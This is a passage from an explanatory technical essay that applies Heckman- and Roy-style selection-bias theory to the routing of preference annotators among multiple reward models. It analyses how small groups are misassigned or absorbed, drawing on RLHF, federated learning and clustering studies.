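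If $u$ and $v$ are correlated, the people who work have unusual values of $u$. To find out how unusual, write $u=\rho\sigma v+e$, where $e$ is unrelated to $v$. Selection depends only on $v$ and the observed $z$, so $e$ still averages zero among people who work. But $v$ doesn't, because everyone who works has $v>-z\gamma$. With $\phi$ for the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ for the area to the left of a point, the average of $v$ above $-c$ is $\phi(c)/\Phi(c)$. Therefore

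$$E[y\mid x,\text{selected}]=x\beta+\rho\sigma\,\lambda(z\gamma),\qquad \lambda(c)=\frac{\phi(c)}{\Phi(c)}$$

The function $\lambda$ is the inverse Mills ratio, which is 0.20 for someone with a 90% chance of working, 0.80 for someone with a 50% chance and 1.75 for someone with a 10% chance. The correction is therefore largest for people who work despite characteristics that make work unlikely. An ordinary regression on workers leaves out the last term, so whatever part of $\lambda$ is correlated with $x$ ends up in the estimate of $\beta$.

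Heckman's estimator puts the missing term back in two steps:

1. Using everyone, employed or not, fit a probit model, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome with a normal curve. This gives an estimate of $\gamma$, and so a value of $\lambda$ for each person.
2. Using only employed people, regress wages on $x$ and the estimated $\lambda$. The coefficient on $\lambda$ estimates $\rho\sigma$, and the other coefficients estimate $\beta$.

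If the coefficient on $\lambda$ is close to zero, there is little sign of selection on unobserved characteristics. The usual second-step standard errors are wrong, partly because $\lambda$ is itself estimated. *Asymptotic Covariance Matrices of Two-Stage Probit and Two-Stage Tobit Methods* (Maddala, Lee and Trost, 1980) derives the large-sample variances for a broader class of models in which people move between two sets of equations.

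### Why the correction needs an excluded variable

The two steps work much better if $z$ includes a variable that affects selection but has no direct effect on the outcome. Economists call this assumption of no direct effect an exclusion restriction. Early studies of women's wages used children this way, assuming that having children affects whether a woman works but not the wage employers offer her. Two women with the same education but different numbers of children then have the same $x\beta$ but different values of $\lambda$, which makes it possible to separate the two terms in the regression.

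The standard criticism of Heckman's estimator concerns the case without an excluded variable, where $z$ and $x$ contain the same characteristics. The regression can then separate $\lambda(x\gamma)$ from $x\beta$ only because $\lambda$ is curved, and over much of its range $\lambda$ is nearly straight. If people's chances of selection lie between 16% and 84%, a straight line accounts for about 99% of the variation in $\lambda$. This makes the standard error of the coefficient on $\lambda$ about ten times larger than if $\lambda$ were unrelated to the other variables. The remaining curvature comes from the assumption of normality, so if that assumption is wrong, the correction may be wrong as well.

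Honore and Heckman (1990), in *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model*, showed how much Roy's model depends on the assumption that log skills are normal. Under that assumption, earnings data identify the model without any excluded variable or even any characteristics of the workers. A researcher can recover the distribution for each occupation from the earnings of the whole population, without knowing which occupation each worker is in. If skills can have any distribution, the model has no testable implications and earnings data cannot identify it.

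Defenders of the method have several replies. Honore and Heckman proved that data from several markets with enough variation in prices, or enough variation in workers' characteristics, can replace the normality assumption and restore the model's empirical content. Most implications of Roy's normal model also hold if differences in log skills follow a log-concave distribution, as the normal and many other single-peaked distributions do. Patrick Puhani, who reviewed simulation studies of the estimator in 2000, gave a more practical reply. He advised researchers to check first how strongly $\lambda$ is correlated with the other variables. If the correlation is a problem, he found ordinary regression on the selected sample the more robust of the simple methods, even though it ignores selection. If not, he preferred to estimate both equations together by maximum likelihood, although the two-step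 method also gave reasonable results.

So the correction can work, but researchers have to defend the exclusion restriction with knowledge about the world, because they can rarely tell from the data whether children affect wage offers directly. A developer who wanted to use the correction on preference data would have to make the same kind of argument about some characteristic of annotators.

### From one selected group to many

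Heckman's basic model has one outcome equation. A switching regression has one for each regime, for example one for union jobs and one for nonunion jobs, plus a rule that determines which regime a person is in. If the unobserved influences on the rule are related to those on wages, the switching is endogenous, and the average wage in each regime includes a correction term:

$$E[y_1\mid \text{regime 1}]=x\beta_1+\rho_1\sigma_1\frac{\phi(z\gamma)}{\Phi(z\gamma)},\qquad E[y_2\mid \text{regime 2}]=x\beta_2-\rho_2\sigma_2\frac{\phi(z\gamma)}{1-\Phi(z\gamma)}$$

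The signs differ because regime 1 contains people with high values of $v$ and regime 2 contains people with low values. A mixture of reward models has a similar form.

In some switching models, nobody observes the regime. Maddala (1986), in *Disequilibrium, Self-Selection and Switching Models*, pointed out that models of self-selection nearly always assume that the researcher knows who is in which regime, while models of markets out of balance mostly assume that the researcher doesn't. The classic example of the second kind is Ray Fair and Dwight Jaffee's 1972 model of the housing market, in which the number of sales is the smaller of supply and demand, and the researcher can't tell from the sales figures which of the two was the limit.

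Preference data without group labels also has unknown regimes. *Labor Market Segmentation and the Union Wage Premium* (1986) is the nearest precedent in labor economics. It builds on an earlier study by the same researchers, which fitted a switching regression with unknown regimes to wages and identified a high-wage sector and a low-wage sector. The 1986 paper then estimated three wage equations, one for union workers and a separate one for nonunion workers in each of the two sectors. Like clusters of annotators, the sectors depend on the assumed number of equations and the assumed shape of the noise.

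Maddala was troubled that economists had applied disequilibrium models mechanically, without discussing what causes the disequilibrium. The same complaint could be made about developers who choose two or five sub-models without a reason to expect two or five kinds of preference.

With more than two alternatives, a single inverse Mills ratio is no longer enough. A worker who chooses the best of $K$ occupations has compared it with $K-1$ others, and each comparison carries information about the unobserved part of the wage. Jeffrey Dubin and Daniel McFadden dealt with this in 1984, in a study of how much electricity households use given the appliances they have chosen. They assumed that the unobserved part of electricity use is a linear function of the unobserved influences on the appliance choice. For a household that chose alternative $k$, this leads to one correction term for each alternative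 $l$ that it did not choose,

$$\frac{P_l\ln P_l}{1-P_l}+\ln P_k$$

where $P_l$ is the estimated probability of choosing $l$. With ten alternatives, each outcome equation needs nine extra coefficients.

Gordon Dahl needed a simpler method for his 2002 study of American workers, who can choose among 50 states. He assumed that the bias depends on only a few of the probabilities, such as the probability of the move the worker actually made, and estimated the form of the relationship from the data. He found that educated workers tend to move to states where education pays well, so uncorrected estimates of the return to education in a state are generally too high. *Simulation estimation of polychotomous-choice sample selection models* (Lee, 2012) instead uses simulation to calculate the selection terms in models with many alternatives or several selection criteria.

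All these corrections require data. A sub-model trained on a large cluster could probably support nine additional coefficients, but one trained on 30 people with five comparisons each might not. The corrections would therefore be least precise for the smallest clusters, where one would most want them.

### One population split in two

The inverse Mills ratio also appears in a simple clustering problem. Suppose people's taste for detailed answers follows a single normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so there are no distinct groups. A developer nevertheless asks for two clusters and assigns each person to the nearer center. This is best-fit routing for two normal sub-models with equal variances.

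By symmetry, the best border is at 0. The upper center is then the average taste of the people above 0:

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty t\,\phi(t)\,dt}{1/2}=\frac{\phi(0)}{1/2}=\frac{0.399}{0.5}=0.798$$

The integral equals $\phi(0)$ because the derivative of $\phi(t)$ is $-t\phi(t)$. The result equals $\lambda(0)$, the correction that Heckman's formula gives for a person with a 50% chance of selection when $\rho$ and $\sigma$ are both 1. The lower center is at −0.798. The midpoint between the centers is still 0, so another round changes nothing.

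A different starting point doesn't prevent this. If the border starts at 1, the centers move to −0.29 and 1.53, which puts the next border at 0.62. The one after that is at 0.39, and the border keeps moving toward 0. If the developer asks for three clusters, the best centers are at −1.22, 0 and 1.22, although there are still no groups.

The fit improves, with the average squared distance between a person and the nearest center falling from 1 to 0.36. But 31% of people, those with moderate tastes, are closer to the overall average than to the center of their own cluster, so a single model would have represented them better. The developer would see two clusters of equal size, with centers 1.6 standard deviations apart, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that half the population wants detail and half wants brevity.

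### How closely does routing resemble choosing a job?

The table matches the parts of the wage models to the parts of best-fit routing.

| Element | Wage models | Best-fit routing |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A person's wage | A person's recorded choices |
| Alternatives | Occupations | Sub-models |
| Selection rule | Take the job that pays best | Use the sub-model with the highest likelihood |
| What nobody observes | The wage in the other job | The group that the person belongs to |
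| Excluded variable | Affects the choice of job but not the wage | Predicts the group but has no effect on choices within it |

Like Roy's below-average hunters, a sub-model can do worse on the comparisons routed to it than it would on the whole dataset. Suppose that 70% of choices are A and 30% are B. A confident sub-model gives A a probability of 0.9, and a hesitant one gives it 0.55. If each comparison is routed separately, every A goes to the confident sub-model and every B goes to the hesitant one, which gives B a probability of 0.45 rather than 0.1. The hesitant sub-model would have an average loss of 0.66 over the whole dataset. On the comparisons it receives, its loss before refitting is 0.80, which is worse than the 0.69 from guessing.

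The hesitant sub-model therefore gets the records that the other sub-model predicts badly, even though it may not predict them well itself. With many prompts and several sub-models, such a cluster could collect people who have nothing in common except that the other sub-models predicted them badly. A developer who named the cluster would then be mistaking unrelated people for a real group.

An excluded variable for routing would predict which group people belong to but not otherwise affect what they choose. Language might qualify if one group mostly speaks Spanish and its Spanish and English speakers have the same preferences. This idea is close to Langevin's finding that extra variables make hard classification safer. Routing by likelihood alone uses no such variable, because it depends only on the prompts, the responses, the choices and the current sub-models. Developers could create an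 excluded variable by sending some records to sub-models at random, an option labor economists lack.

The analogy fails because hunters choose their occupation based on their potential wages, whereas in the usual model of diverse preferences, people belong to a group before they make any comparisons. Chance variation in an answer doesn't change their group. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues draw this distinction in general terms. The process that determines which model produced an observation is exogenous in a mixture, meaning that it does not depend on the outputs, but endogenous under self-selection, where it does. A developer who knew everyone's true group could use ordinary training within each group without any correction, but a labor economist who knows everyone's occupation still has to correct for selection.

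The selection bias in best-fit routing comes from the algorithm, so the developer knows the selection rule exactly. Heckman's first step has to estimate how people decide whether to work, and part of that decision remains unobserved. A developer, by contrast, can run the routing rule on any record and see which sub-model would receive it. No one can observe what a hunter would have earned from fishing, but a comparison routed to sub-model 1 stays in the dataset, and sub-model 2 can still score it. Soft assignment uses this by letting each sub-model learn from every record.

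Choices between two responses are also less informative than wages. The inverse Mills ratio describes the average of a normal variable above a cutoff, but a comparison has only two possible results. When hard routing of single comparisons leaves a cluster with only A choices, no correction can recover the true preference rate from that cluster's records alone. *Sharp Bounds in the Binary Roy Model* studies selection with yes-or-no outcomes and derives ranges for the unknown quantities without assuming a particular distribution.

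When each person makes several comparisons, a correction is possible, but it can make the estimate worse. In the earlier example of 90 majority and 10 minority members, routing by likelihood alone gave the minority sub-model everyone who chose A at most twice in five comparisons, and the sub-model learned a rate of 0.31. A Heckman-style correction would look for the underlying rate that produces an average of 31% among those people. That rate is 0.50, which is much further than 0.31 from the minority's true rate of 0.3.

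The correction goes wrong because it treats everyone in the cluster as a member of one population, although most of them belong to the majority. Their presence raises the estimate and the cutoff lowers it, so correcting only for the cutoff leaves the estimate too high. When the method weights the clusters by group size, the cluster contains fewer majority members, and the same correction changes the estimate from 0.15 to 0.39, which is better but still not correct. A developer therefore has to deal with wrongly assigned people and selected choices together.

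### Recovering several models from the largest output

Economists proved long ago that, in some simple cases, their estimators approach the truth as the amount of data grows. Until recently, though, nobody had algorithms with guarantees for a limited amount of data and computing time. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues provided the first ones for linear models. In their setting there are $k$ unknown vectors of coefficients $w_1,\dots,w_k$. Each input $x$ has $d$ features and produces $k$ outputs, of which a researcher sees only one. In the most studied case it is the largest:

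$$y=\max_{j\in\{1,\dots,k\}}\big(w_j^{\top}x+\xi_j\big)$$

where $\xi_j$ is noise. If the researcher also sees which model produced the output, as with a villager whose occupation is on record, the problem is comparatively easy. The algorithm estimates all the coefficients to within an error $\varepsilon$ in time polynomial in $d$, $k$ and $1/\varepsilon$, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of these quantities. It handles many selection rules besides the maximum, as long as the researcher knows the rule. It also requires that each model supply the observed output at least a fraction $\alpha/k$ of the time, and the amount of data it needs grows as $\alpha$ shrinks.

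The algorithm maximizes a likelihood that averages over the unobserved outputs. With independent normal noise, this objective has a single best solution, which gradient descent can find. Dividing the data by model and running a separate regression on each part gives biased estimates, for the reason Roy identified.

If the researcher sees incomes but not occupations, even unlimited data might not have been enough to determine the coefficients. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that it is, provided that the inputs follow a standard normal distribution. The algorithms for this harder problem also need the vectors to have limited length, at most $B$, and to be sufficiently distinct:

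$$|\langle w_i,w_j\rangle|\le \min\big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2,\lVert w_j\rVert^2\big)-\Delta^2\quad\text{for } i\ne j$$

Roughly, this condition prevents one model from dominating another so much that the data contain too little information about the dominated model. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Zhou (2025) note in *Can SGD Select Good Fishermen?* that no method can identify the coefficients without such a separation condition.

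Later researchers developed more efficient methods under the same basic conditions. In the table, "poly" means a polynomial in the quantities listed, and $B$ and $\Delta$ are held fixed in the first four rows.

| Result | Noise | Data needed | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, $k=2$ | Independent normal | $\mathrm{poly}(d,1/\varepsilon)$ | $\mathrm{poly}(d,1/\varepsilon)$ |
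| Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, any $k$, error $1/\mathrm{poly}(k)$ | Independent normal | $\mathrm{poly}(d)\,e^{\mathrm{poly}(k)}$ | $\mathrm{poly}(d)\,e^{\mathrm{poly}(k)}$ |
| Gaitonde and Mossel, 2024 | Light-tailed, correlation may be unknown | About $d\cdot\mathrm{poly}(k,1/\varepsilon)$ | $\mathrm{poly}(d,k,1/\varepsilon)+(\log k/\varepsilon)^{O(k)}$ |
| Kalavasis and colleagues, 2025 | Independent normal | About $d\cdot\mathrm{poly}(k,1/\varepsilon)$ | $\mathrm{poly}(d,k,1/\varepsilon)+(k\log k)^{O(k)}$ |
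| Zhou, 2026 | Normal, correlation known | About $(dk/\varepsilon)^{\mathrm{poly}(B/\Delta)}$ | About $(dk/\varepsilon)^{\mathrm{poly}(B/\Delta)}$ |

The first general algorithm finds a $k$-dimensional space that approximately contains all the vectors, then searches it exhaustively. *Sample-Efficient Linear Regression with Self-Selection Bias* (Gaitonde and Mossel, 2024) gives a test for candidate vectors that needs far fewer observations and can reuse them across candidates. The search still takes time exponential in $k$.

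Kalavasis and colleagues use that search only to find a rough starting point, then refine it with stochastic gradient descent, which improves the estimates in small steps on random batches of data. The exponential term then no longer depends on the required accuracy. With ten models and a target error of 0.01, it falls from about $4\times10^{23}$ to about $4\times10^{13}$, ignoring constants. As with EM for mixtures of regressions, the refinement works only if it starts close to the truth.

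*Linear Regression with Self-Selection Bias in Polynomial Time* (Zhou, 2026) removed the exponential dependence on $k$ by looking at the inputs instead of testing candidates. When the observed output is very large, the input probably points in nearly the same direction as one of the $k$ unknown vectors, so the inputs with the largest outputs cluster around those directions. The algorithm extracts the longest vectors from these clusters, estimates their lengths with a variant of least squares, subtracts their contribution and repeats the process for the rest. The exponent still depends on $B/\Delta$, so the algorithm can be slow when some vectors are long and others are hard to tell apart.

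These theorems show that selection by outcome does not necessarily destroy information about the underlying models, even when nobody records which model produced which observation. They do not apply directly to mixtures of reward models. Gaitonde and Mossel call the link between self-selection and mixtures of regressions superficial, because in a mixture the choice of model does not depend on the outputs. The theorems also require numerical outputs and normally distributed inputs, whereas a comparison records only which response won. They would fit better if an annotator gave each response a numerical rating based on whichever consideration, such as accuracy, tone or safety, mattered most for that response. The rating would then be the largest of several scores, and the dataset would not show which consideration produced it.

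Even in that case, a consideration that seldom determines the rating would be hard to learn. Gaitonde and Mossel show that their data requirement grows with $k$ at nearly the slowest possible rate, because it essentially matches the inverse of the probability that a given model produces the largest output. If safety determines one rating in a thousand, a developer needs about a thousand ratings on average to see its effect once, and many more to estimate it.

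## Are small groups absorbed by large ones?

Small groups supply few comparisons, so a sub-model trained only on their data may be inaccurate. Best-fit routing may also assign them to another group's sub-model. Collecting more data from everyone helps with the first problem but not the second, as the example with 90 majority and 10 minority members showed. Without routing, these groups would share one reward model with everyone else, so routing should be compared with that pooled model, not with perfect knowledge of each group.

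### What a pooled reward model does to a minority

Before they tried routing, Chakraborty and colleagues measured how accurately a pooled reward model predicts a minority's preferences. They simulated two groups of annotators by giving GPT-4 one of two instructions for choosing between responses. One group preferred answers an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other preferred answers only a PhD student in the field could understand. The researchers trained one reward model on everyone's comparisons and varied the ratio of the two groups. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, weights each group's accuracy by its size.

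| Majority : minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Plain average | Weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

At 2:1 the model predicts the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin toss would, and at 10:1 it is right about them only 42% of the time. Chakraborty and colleagues report overall accuracy as the unweighted average of the groups' accuracies, which falls as the minority shrinks. A developer who tested on a sample with the same mix of people as the training data would instead see an average weighted by group size. That average is highest at 10:1, where accuracy for the minority is lowest.

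They also proved a lower bound on the distance between the pooled model's parameters $\phi^*$ and those of group $u$:

$$\lVert\phi^*-\phi_u^*\rVert\ \ge\ \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the data, $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its choices are, and $D$ limits the size of the features. The factor $1-\eta_u$ is 0.5 for a group that makes up half the population, 0.9 for a 10% minority and 0.99 for a 1% minority. So by this measure a pooled model fits a 10% minority almost as badly as a 1% minority.

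### A routing test with equal groups

Chakraborty and colleagues were among the first to route people to reward models by fit. They used hard assignment and did not weight the models by group size, which amounts to routing by likelihood alone.

They tested it on 60 simulated users, 30 from each of two groups, and repeated the test with three pairs of opposing instructions. Besides the school and PhD pair, they instructed GPT-4 to prefer concise or very informative answers in one pair, and friendly or unfriendly answers in the other. The method had sorted all the users correctly after the fourth round.

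This is good evidence that routing can work, but the conditions were favorable. The groups were equal in size and wanted opposite things, and a language model following one fixed instruction is probably more consistent than a human annotator. A smaller experiment with film reviews used groups that made up 80% and 20% of the data, but the researchers reported how the finished chatbot behaved, not how well the method sorted people into groups.

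Once the reward models are ready, max-min training repeatedly finds the group that the chatbot serves worst and updates the chatbot toward that group's reward model. GPT-4 judged, on 50 test prompts, whether each group would prefer the resulting chatbot's responses to the original's. The win rate was 57.5% for the school group and 60.0% for the PhD group. A chatbot trained with a single reward model, fit to data pooled at a 10:1 ratio, had win rates of 55.1% and 45.1%.

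That comparison overstates the benefit of routing, because the routed system was trained on equal-sized groups. The pooled model trained at 1:1 won 56.0% and 52.0%. Across the six simulated groups, the max-min chatbot beat the 1:1 pooled model by an average of 2.9 percentage points. With 50 prompts, each prompt counts for two points, so most of these gains could be due to chance.

### Too little data, even when the groups are known

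Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, assumed that the developer already knows everyone's group, so no one could be misassigned. They repeated the film-review experiment with minority shares from 1% to 20%. In this experiment, a simulated majority wants positive reviews and a simulated minority wants short ones. The max-min chatbot served the minority worse as the minority's share fell, and the minority's scores approached the majority's only when its share reached about 20%.

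With known groups, the natural explanation is scarce data. For a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ features, the bound on a separate model's error shrinks in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{N_u}}$$

where $N_u$ is the number of comparisons from group $u$ and $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. If the whole dataset has $N$ comparisons, a group with 1% of them has a bound ten times as large as a model trained on all $N$ would have.

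The remedy in *SharedRep-RLHF* is to let groups share what they have in common. Instead of learning $d$ separate weights for each group, the method writes them as

$$\theta_u = B\,w_u$$

The method learns the matrix $B$ from everyone, and each of its $K$ columns is a trait, such as brevity. The vector $w_u$ gives the group's own mix of these traits as positive weights that add up to one. With 1,000 features and two traits, a minority's comparisons have to determine only one number, the split between the traits, instead of 1,000.

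Mukherjee and colleagues derive an error bound for this method that depends on $N$ and not on $N_u$. The bound cannot hold for a group with almost no data, because only the group's own comparisons contain information about $w_u$. But the basic argument, that the minority has far less to learn from its own data, is sound.

They tested the method on two main tasks, both with simulated preferences. For film reviews, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority's score was 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. For school math problems, the majority's score was 80% brevity and 20% correctness. The minority's score replaced brevity with "Socratic" explanation, which uses guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score.

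| Minority share | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared traits | Math, separate models | Math, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

A max-min chatbot trained on the true scores reached 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on math. Sharing traits helped at every group size on reviews. On math, where the groups want nearly opposite styles, it helped groups of up to 10% and hurt groups of 15% or more. This is probably because the shared traits restrict what the minority's model can represent, and that restriction outweighs the benefit of sharing once the group has enough data of its own.

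Scarcity explains only part of these results. With separate models for reviews, raising the minority's share from 1% to 20% closed only about 38% of the gap to the chatbot trained on the true scores. In math, the minority did better at 1% than at 5%, which suggests some of the variation comes from the training runs themselves.

An inaccurate minority model can also hurt the majority. The extended version of *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that when the minority was 1%, the majority scored 0.45 on reviews with separate models and 0.69 with shared traits. Max-min training optimizes for the reward model of whichever group seems worst off, so if that model is mostly noise, the chatbot probably gets worse for everyone.

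The extended version also covers a dialogue task in which the majority has the lower scores. In that task, sharing raised the minority's win rate against the chatbot trained on the true scores only from 33% to 34% with a 1% minority, and from 30% to 32% with a 10% minority.

### When is a separate model better than a pooled one?

Mukherjee and colleagues compared their method with separate models and with the true scores, but not with a pooled reward model. A simple calculation shows when a small group would be better off without a model of its own.

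Suppose that the developer knows the groups and asks one question, whether people prefer A or B. The minority has share $\pi$ and picks A with probability $p$, while the majority picks A with probability $q$. A pooled model learns the average, so for the minority it is off by $(1-\pi)(q-p)$. A separate model has no such bias, but its estimate from $n$ comparisons varies by chance. It has the smaller expected squared error if

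$$n>\frac{p(1-p)}{(1-\pi)^2(q-p)^2}$$

With $p=0.3$, $q=0.7$ and a 10% minority, two comparisons are enough for the minority's own sub-model to be more accurate than the pooled model. If the minority's rate is 0.6 instead, it takes 30. Real reward models can generalize across prompts, but covering a wide range of prompts would still take many more than 30 comparisons. So a pooled model can serve a small group better than the group's own sub-model if the group mostly agrees with the majority, but it is clearly worse if the two want opposite things.

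This formula depends mainly on how many comparisons the group has supplied and hardly at all on the group's share. At a 1% share, the second case requires 25 comparisons instead of 30. The 20% threshold from the film-review experiment therefore should not be read as a general rule. In a dataset ten times as large, a 2% minority would supply as many comparisons as a 20% minority did in the original.

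### What happens when the groups are unknown

The closest theory for routing people by loss comes from federated learning, where users' data stay on their own devices and only model updates go to a central server. Ghosh, Yin and colleagues proposed one such method, IFCA, in *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning* (2020). In each round, the server sends $k$ models to the devices. Each device picks the model with the lowest loss on its own data and sends back an update for it. The server then combines the updates for each model. This is best-fit routing with hard assignment, although their study used synthetic numbers and images instead of preferences.

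For linear models with normal noise of size $\sigma$, they proved that the final error is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma}{p}\sqrt{\frac{d}{mn}}\;+\;\exp\!\Big(-c\Big(\frac{s}{s+1}\Big)^{2}n\Big)$$

where $p$ is the smallest group's share, $m$ the number of devices, $n$ the number of data points each device uses for a step, $s$ the squared distance between the closest models divided by $\sigma^2$, and $c$ a constant. If the developer knew the groups, the best achievable error for the smallest would be about $\sigma\sqrt{d/(pmn)}$. Not knowing them therefore multiplies the first part of the guarantee by $1/\sqrt{p}$, which is 3.2 for a 10% group and 10 for a 1% group.

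The exponential term accounts for devices that choose the wrong model. It does not contain $m$, so recruiting more people does not change it. Only more data per person makes it smaller.

For a broader class of loss functions, the guarantee weakens much faster as the smallest group shrinks. Its leading term grows as $p^{-5/2}$, so shrinking that group from 50% to 5% multiplies the term by 316, compared with 10 in the linear case. These are upper bounds on the error, and IFCA may do much better in practice.

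The guarantee for linear models also has several conditions:

- Each model must start within a quarter of the smallest distance between any two true models.
- The smallest group must contain at least on the order of $\log m$ devices.
- In each step, the smallest group must supply at least on the order of $d$ data points. A reward model that trains only a final layer of 1,000 weights would thus need about 1,000 comparisons from the smallest group per step, up to a constant.
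- The analysis uses one part of each device's data to choose a model and another part to update it.

The last condition matters most for selection bias. Ghosh and colleagues split the data to make the proof manageable but did not do so in their experiments. Splitting also removes the source of the bias, so their guarantee does not cover the usual version of best-fit routing, which uses the same data twice.

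Their experiments compared IFCA with a pooled model. They rotated images of handwritten digits by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees to create four groups of equal size. Each of the 4,800 devices held 50 images. IFCA classified 94.2% of the test images correctly, the pooled model 86.7%, and models trained on a single device's data 63.3%. The researchers gave IFCA a small advantage by testing each device with whichever of the four models had the lowest loss on that device's test data, but the gain of 7.5 points over the pooled model is still convincing for groups that are equal in size and clearly different. They also kept the groups equal in their synthetic tests, so these results do not show how IFCA treats a minority.

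Small groups are also easier to disrupt. Tao, Yang and Kulkarni (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning*, studied a version of IFCA in which some devices send arbitrary updates and may all join the smallest cluster. One of their guarantees requires the share of such devices to be below one eighth of the smallest group's share. If the smallest group has 100 of 1,000 devices, the guarantee covers at most 12 that send arbitrary updates.

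### Finding a small group in the first place

In the example with 90 and 10 people, the sub-models started at the true values. A developer doesn't know these values and usually starts them at random values, which makes it even harder for small groups.

Zilber and Nadler (2023), in *Imbalanced Mixed Linear Regression*, simulated observations from three linear equations with shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, 300 coefficients each and very little noise. With a moderate-sized sample, EM, gradient descent and alternating minimization all got stuck at wrong solutions, even when there was no noise. Giving EM the true shares hardly helped, although weighting by size reduced the total number of misassigned people in the earlier example. Here the observations were precise enough to identify their equation, so the algorithms failed because of how they searched for a solution.

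No method can determine the coefficients with fewer than $d/p$ observations, where $p$ is the smallest share. That minimum is 3,000 for the simulated mixture and would be 900 for three equal groups. EM and gradient descent typically began to succeed at about 8,000 observations.

Zilber and Nadler's own method, Mix-IRLS, needed about 3,500. It fits one group at a time, starting with the largest, and treats everything else as outliers, using a form of regression that gives outliers little weight. Observations with a poor fit go to the next round, which fits the largest remaining group. The method sets aside those with a moderate fit until the end, because their group is still unclear.

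Most methods do best with equal groups, but the guarantee for Mix-IRLS requires unequal ones. With two groups, unlimited data and no noise, the guarantee holds if the smaller group is less than about a third of the population. With three equal groups, Mix-IRLS needed about as much data as the other methods.

The idea behind Zilber and Nadler's method is useful for preference data because it treats a poor fit as possible evidence of an undiscovered group instead of forcing every record into an existing cluster. But a single choice between two responses reveals a poor fit much less clearly than a precise number does, so a developer would have to apply the idea to people who have made many comparisons. Zilber and Nadler did not test it on preferences.

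### Why hard clustering prefers equal sizes

Routing by likelihood alone also tends to split the data evenly, as Kearns and colleagues predicted. The tendency is easiest to see in *k*-means, which assigns each point to the nearest center and then moves each center to the average of its points. With two clusters of sizes $N_1$ and $N_2$ and centers $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, minimizing the squared distances is the same as maximizing

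$$N_1N_2\,\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2$$

as *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024) explains. For a given distance between the centers, the product $N_1N_2$ is largest when the clusters are equal. Researchers call this tendency the uniform effect. *Hearing Lips in Noise* (2023), a paper on speech recognition, credits the observation to Xiong and colleagues (2006) and describes how the center of a small cluster gradually moves into the majority's territory.

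The formula also shows how far apart two groups must be for *k*-means to favor separating them. Suppose both are normally distributed along one line with a standard deviation of 1, and their means are $D$ apart. One division separates the groups correctly. The other cuts the majority in half at its mean and puts the whole minority with the nearer half. For a 10% minority, *k*-means gives the correct division a better score only if $D$ is above 3.4. The limit is 4.5 for a 5% minority and 8.8 for a 1% minority. At a distance of eight standard deviations, a 1% minority would be visible on a plot as a separate group, but *k*-means would still give splitting the majority a better score.

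Simulations in other domains show the same thing. *Expectation Distance-based Distributional Clustering for Noise-Robustness* (2021) generated groups of 2,000, 500 and 500 points that were plainly visible in a plot, but *k*-means scored 0.73, where 1 is perfect. In an example from *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017), *k*-means failed with the correct number of clusters, three, but with six it found both small groups and divided the large one into four. Using too many clusters can therefore keep small groups from being absorbed, although the developer then has to work out which clusters belong together.

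The bias toward equal sizes doesn't always work against unusual points. *Clustering* (2018) notes that *k*-means may split a dense cloud of points and group some of them with distant points. The rule for replacing failed clusters also matters. *Small Is Not Dead* (2026) compared a rule based on the number of points in a cluster with one based on distances. On one dataset with 1,024 clusters, the average error of the worst-fitting 0.1% of points was 19,300 with the count rule and 4,160 with the distance rule. Cluster sizes were equally uneven under both rules, so comparing them would not have revealed this difference.

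### How small is too small?

The earlier example can show how misassignment depends on group size. Majority members still choose A with probability 0.7 and minority members with probability 0.3, and the two sub-models start at these true values. The table shows the result of the first round of hard assignment for different minority shares.

| Minority share | Minority members who reach the minority cluster, weighted by group size: 5 comparisons | Same, 25 comparisons | Majority members as a share of the minority cluster, likelihood alone: 5 comparisons | Same, 25 comparisons |
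|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 84% | 98% | 23% | 3% |
| 20% | 53% | 96% | 44% | 7% |
| 10% | 53% | 96% | 64% | 14% |
| 5% | 17% | 90% | 79% | 25% |
| 1% | 0% | 81% | 95% | 64% |

Both rules absorb small groups, but in different ways. Weighting by group size requires stronger evidence to assign someone to the rarer group. With five comparisons and a minority share below 1.4%, even a person who chose B every time is assigned to the majority cluster, so the minority cluster is empty. Using likelihood alone assigns 84% of the minority to the minority cluster regardless of the group's size, but when the minority share is below about 16%, most people in that cluster belong to the majority.

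Soft assignment can still learn the right values in this example, but it does not determine which sub-model each person should get. When the minority is 1% of people, someone who chose B five times out of five has only a 41% chance of belonging to it. If the developer has to pick one sub-model for this person, the majority's is the better guess.

A pooled model would always give response A, which only the majority prefers. With a 10% minority, 90 of 100 people would get the response their group prefers. Assigning people to groups by likelihood alone, with five comparisons each, does this for only 84 people, while also weighting by group size does it for about 93. The figure for likelihood alone is 84 at every group size, so it serves more people than the pooled model only if the minority is larger than about 16%. With 25 comparisons each, the figure rises to 98, and the minority only has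 to be larger than about 2%.

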